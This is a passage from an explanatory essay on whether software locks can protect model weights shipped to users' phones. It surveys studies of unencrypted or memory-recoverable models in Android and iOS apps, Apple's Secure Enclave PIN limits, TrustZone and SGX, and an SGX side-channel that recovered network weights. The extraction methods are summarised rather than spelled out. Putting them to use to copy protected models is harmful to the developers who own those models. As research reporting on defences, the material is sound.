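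The closest equivalent for a locked model is an app that ships encrypted weights together with their key. The study is also relevant to paying customers, because Speith and colleagues note that even if the keys were stored perfectly, the decrypted component would still be in the computer's memory while the tool worked on it. They say that running the whole tool in secure hardware wouldn't be enough either, since the finished chip layout contains the design. This is less of a problem for models, because their answers don't contain their weights.

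### Models inside phone apps

Phone apps have contained neural networks for years, mostly small ones for jobs such as recognising faces or reading bank cards. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from one American and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran a model on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) stored their models without encryption, so anyone who unpacked one of them had a working copy of its model.

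The researchers also ran some of the apps that did encrypt their models. In 66% of the apps they analysed this way, they recovered the decrypted model from memory using methods they describe as unsophisticated. One developer had encrypted its model several times, but this gave no protection once the app had decrypted it. The researchers recovered 18 different models, which were used in 347 apps because many app makers buy the same models from a few suppliers.

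In slides on the study, Sun, Sun and colleagues report that they contacted 12 major vendors and that five replied. Two of the vendors hadn't known about the leaks or their impact, and two knew of the impact but had no good solution.

*SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a larger study four years later, found no improvement. It searched about 210,000 Android apps dating from 2020 onwards and found 16,500 models, of which 48.81% were unprotected. Many apps contained identical files, and among the roughly 3,000 distinct models, 33.83% were unprotected. These percentages count models, while the earlier study's 41% counts apps, so comparing them doesn't show a trend. Within the *SoK* sample, however, the unprotected share rose over the four years.

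Encryption was fast enough for these apps, since decrypting a 1 MB model took 0.02 seconds on a Pixel 6 phone. Nayan and colleagues suggest that the reason developers leave models unprotected is that most available tools work only with one vendor's products or one type of model file.

Evidence about iPhones is more limited. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023) found that developers had obfuscated only 10.63% of the models in its sample. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) examined 1,137 model files and related items in Apple's Core ML formats and found readable weights in 368 of them. The other 769 were not necessarily protected, since the analysis found no encryption it recognised in any of these formats.

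An attacker may not need to understand a model to use it. According to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), an automated tool called DeMistify reused models from 1,250 of 1,511 top mobile apps. The tool generates scripts that run the model for a new purpose, which is another example of code lifting.

These surveys show that developers rarely protected their models and that ordinary encryption helped little while an app was running. They are weak evidence about the best protection a developer could build, because most of the developers had put little effort into protection.

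### Breaks that nobody publishes, and locks that nobody breaks

The public record overrepresents broken products, because products that resist attack usually don't lead to papers or news stories. Someone who fails to extract a key has little to publish, and a company whose protection is working has no reason to describe it.

Nayan and colleagues tried the memory-recovery tool from the earlier app study on ten encrypted models and recovered no complete, usable model. The test mainly shows that this method is hard to automate, rather than that encryption protected the models. Some apps required a local bank account or a phone number from a particular country before they would run the model, and others blocked the tool or never started the model. The tool also had trouble identifying where a model began and ended in memory.

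Successful attacks can also stay secret. Speith and colleagues finished their work on the Xilinx tool in August 2020, more than a year before their paper appeared. During that time, Xilinx's customers could not have learned from published research that its white-box scheme was broken. Speith and colleagues also withheld the results of a seventh case study. Criminals and rival companies have even less reason to publish, so a product with no known break may be secure, untested or already broken in private.

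The two effects push in opposite directions and nobody knows their relative size, so a count of famous failures can't provide a failure rate for software locks. Surveys are more useful because they start with a defined group of apps and report how many were unprotected, although they count only the weaknesses they can detect. The IEEE 1735 study has some of this advantage too, since it covered most of the leading tools in one industry and broke every one it names.

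### How a phone makes a short PIN useful

People protect phones with six-digit codes. A thief who has the phone can't simply try all million codes, because the phone's hardware limits the number of guesses.

Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes a separate processor inside the main chip with its own protected memory. During manufacturing, the chip receives a random secret called the UID, which is different in every device. Software can ask the secure hardware to encrypt something with a key based on the UID but can't read that key, and Apple doesn't keep a copy of the UID. In simplified form, the phone computes

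K = f(PIN, UID)

where an encrypted file would use f(PIN, salt), with a salt that anyone can read. The UID never leaves the chip, so copying the phone's storage to a faster computer doesn't help. The attacker has to make every guess on the phone itself.

Each of these guesses takes about 80 milliseconds, according to Apple's *Passcodes and passwords*. At that rate, trying every six-digit PIN would take about 22 hours, so the phone also adds delays after wrong attempts. The delay is one minute after the fourth wrong attempt and rises to eight hours after the ninth. The delays for nine wrong attempts total more than 12 hours, and restarting the phone doesn't shorten them. After the tenth wrong attempt, the phone is disabled.

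On devices first released in autumn 2020 or later, a second chip enforces the final limit on PIN guesses. It stores a counter, the maximum number of attempts and a value for checking the PIN. The chip adds one to the counter before checking each guess, so cutting the power partway through shouldn't give the attacker an uncounted try. If the count goes over the maximum, the chip erases the data needed to recover the encryption keys. A correct guess resets the counter to zero.

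Ten guesses at a random six-digit PIN have a one in 100,000 chance of success. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the chip's ten-guess limit, since the PIN hasn't been lengthened.

### What a developer could borrow from this design

Apple built this system to protect the phone's owner from a thief. But the medical assistant's developer wants to keep out the owner, who already knows the passcode, so the developer would need secure hardware to apply a similar limit to a different PIN that only paying customers receive.

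If every customer downloads the same file, its encryption also can't depend on a secret in each phone, because the developer doesn't know each chip's UID. The developer could instead encrypt the weights under a long random key and have a server send each phone that key in a form only its secure hardware can open. The hardware would release the key after a correct PIN. AES would protect the file, but the secrecy of the key and the limit on PIN guesses would depend on the hardware.

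This protection disappears if the developer also publishes the same weights as an ordinary file, perhaps for people who want to run the model on a laptop. An attacker could then work on that file instead of the phone, guessing the PIN offline or, if the file contains a password-locked model, retraining it.

Protecting the key doesn't hide the weights once someone enters the correct PIN. When an iPhone reads an encrypted file, for example, its hardware never exposes the file's key to ordinary software, but the decrypted data still goes to the main processor.

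Keeping the weights hidden means running the model inside protected hardware as well. iPhones already do this for Face ID, where the circuits that turn pictures of a face into numbers run in a secure mode with encrypted memory. A language model needs far more memory and computation. Nayan and colleagues note that protected areas are usually too small and slow for large models, which is why designers tried splitting and masking the models.

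*TZ-LLM* (2025) instead aims to run a language model in TrustZone, the protected area of many phone processors. It uses an 8-bit version of Llama-3-8B to measure how much time and memory the basic approach takes. If such a system were fast enough and the protected area stayed secure, a paying customer could use the medical assistant without its weights ever being in memory the customer could read.

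*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of security for models on phones, concludes that existing defences are still partial and reduce speed or ease of use. It also finds that many published attacks rely on strong assumptions about how the model is deployed, so an attack that works in a laboratory doesn't always work on a product.

### Attacks on secure hardware

Secure hardware can also leak what it holds. Spielman, Oswald and colleagues recovered weights from a network running inside SGX, an Intel technology that encrypts a program's memory and hides it even from the computer's administrator (*Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, 2025).

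The leak came from activation functions, which a network applies to its intermediate sums. For many of these functions, standard software libraries run different code depending on the input. SGX hides the numbers, but the operating system can still observe which areas of memory the program uses, and therefore which code ran. By varying the inputs, the researchers could work out the weights used in the sums.

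A test on a small network with 11 inputs recovered all the weights in its first layer, with an average error below 1% after about 20 runs per weight. For deeper layers, it recovered only some of the weights, and only under certain conditions.

The attack assumes an attacker who fully controls the operating system, can run the network repeatedly on inputs of his choice, and knows both the program's code and the network's architecture. He doesn't need to open the computer. A determined phone owner might meet most of these conditions, but he would first have to take over the phone's operating system, and phones don't have SGX. Intel has dropped it from consumer processors but still offers it on servers.

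Recovering one layer of a tiny network is much easier than copying a language model, which has billions of weights in dozens of layers. But the cause of the leak is not confined to tiny networks. Spielman and colleagues found similar functions in many popular machine-learning libraries, and language models use some of them. Intel leaves it to programmers to prevent this kind of leak. They can do so by making the program access memory in the same way for every input, as they have long done in cryptographic software.

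An attacker with physical access to a device can also open its chip and probe the circuits. *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues, 2019) describes such attacks, which usually need a specialised laboratory and expensive equipment, and may destroy several devices before one succeeds. This is a strong deterrent when each phone protects only its owner's messages, but a weaker one when every phone holds the same valuable model, because a single success would cover the cost of all the ruined phones.

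Nvidia sells data-centre graphics processors with a confidential-computing mode, which is meant to hide a customer's data and models from the server's operators. This could let a developer run a private model on rented machines. It doesn't help with a model that runs on a phone, because phones don't contain these processors. If the developer instead sends users' requests to a server, it is no longer distributing the weights to users.

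### Dangerous capabilities stay on servers

When developers consider a capability dangerous, they generally control access to it by keeping the weights private. Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking capabilities, to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber lets security professionals who verify their identity use OpenAI's models with fewer restrictions.

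Both programmes lock access by checking the user's account on computers the user doesn't control. A company can limit password guesses, monitor how people use the model and withdraw access from anyone who misuses it. It can't do any of this with a file on someone else's phone. The companies still have to protect the weights from theft and trust the people they approve.

No major developer appears to have released weights with a dangerous hacking capability and relied on a software lock to prevent its use. This fits the weak record of software locks, but it is only slight evidence about whether such a lock could work, because companies also have commercial reasons to keep their best models on their own servers.
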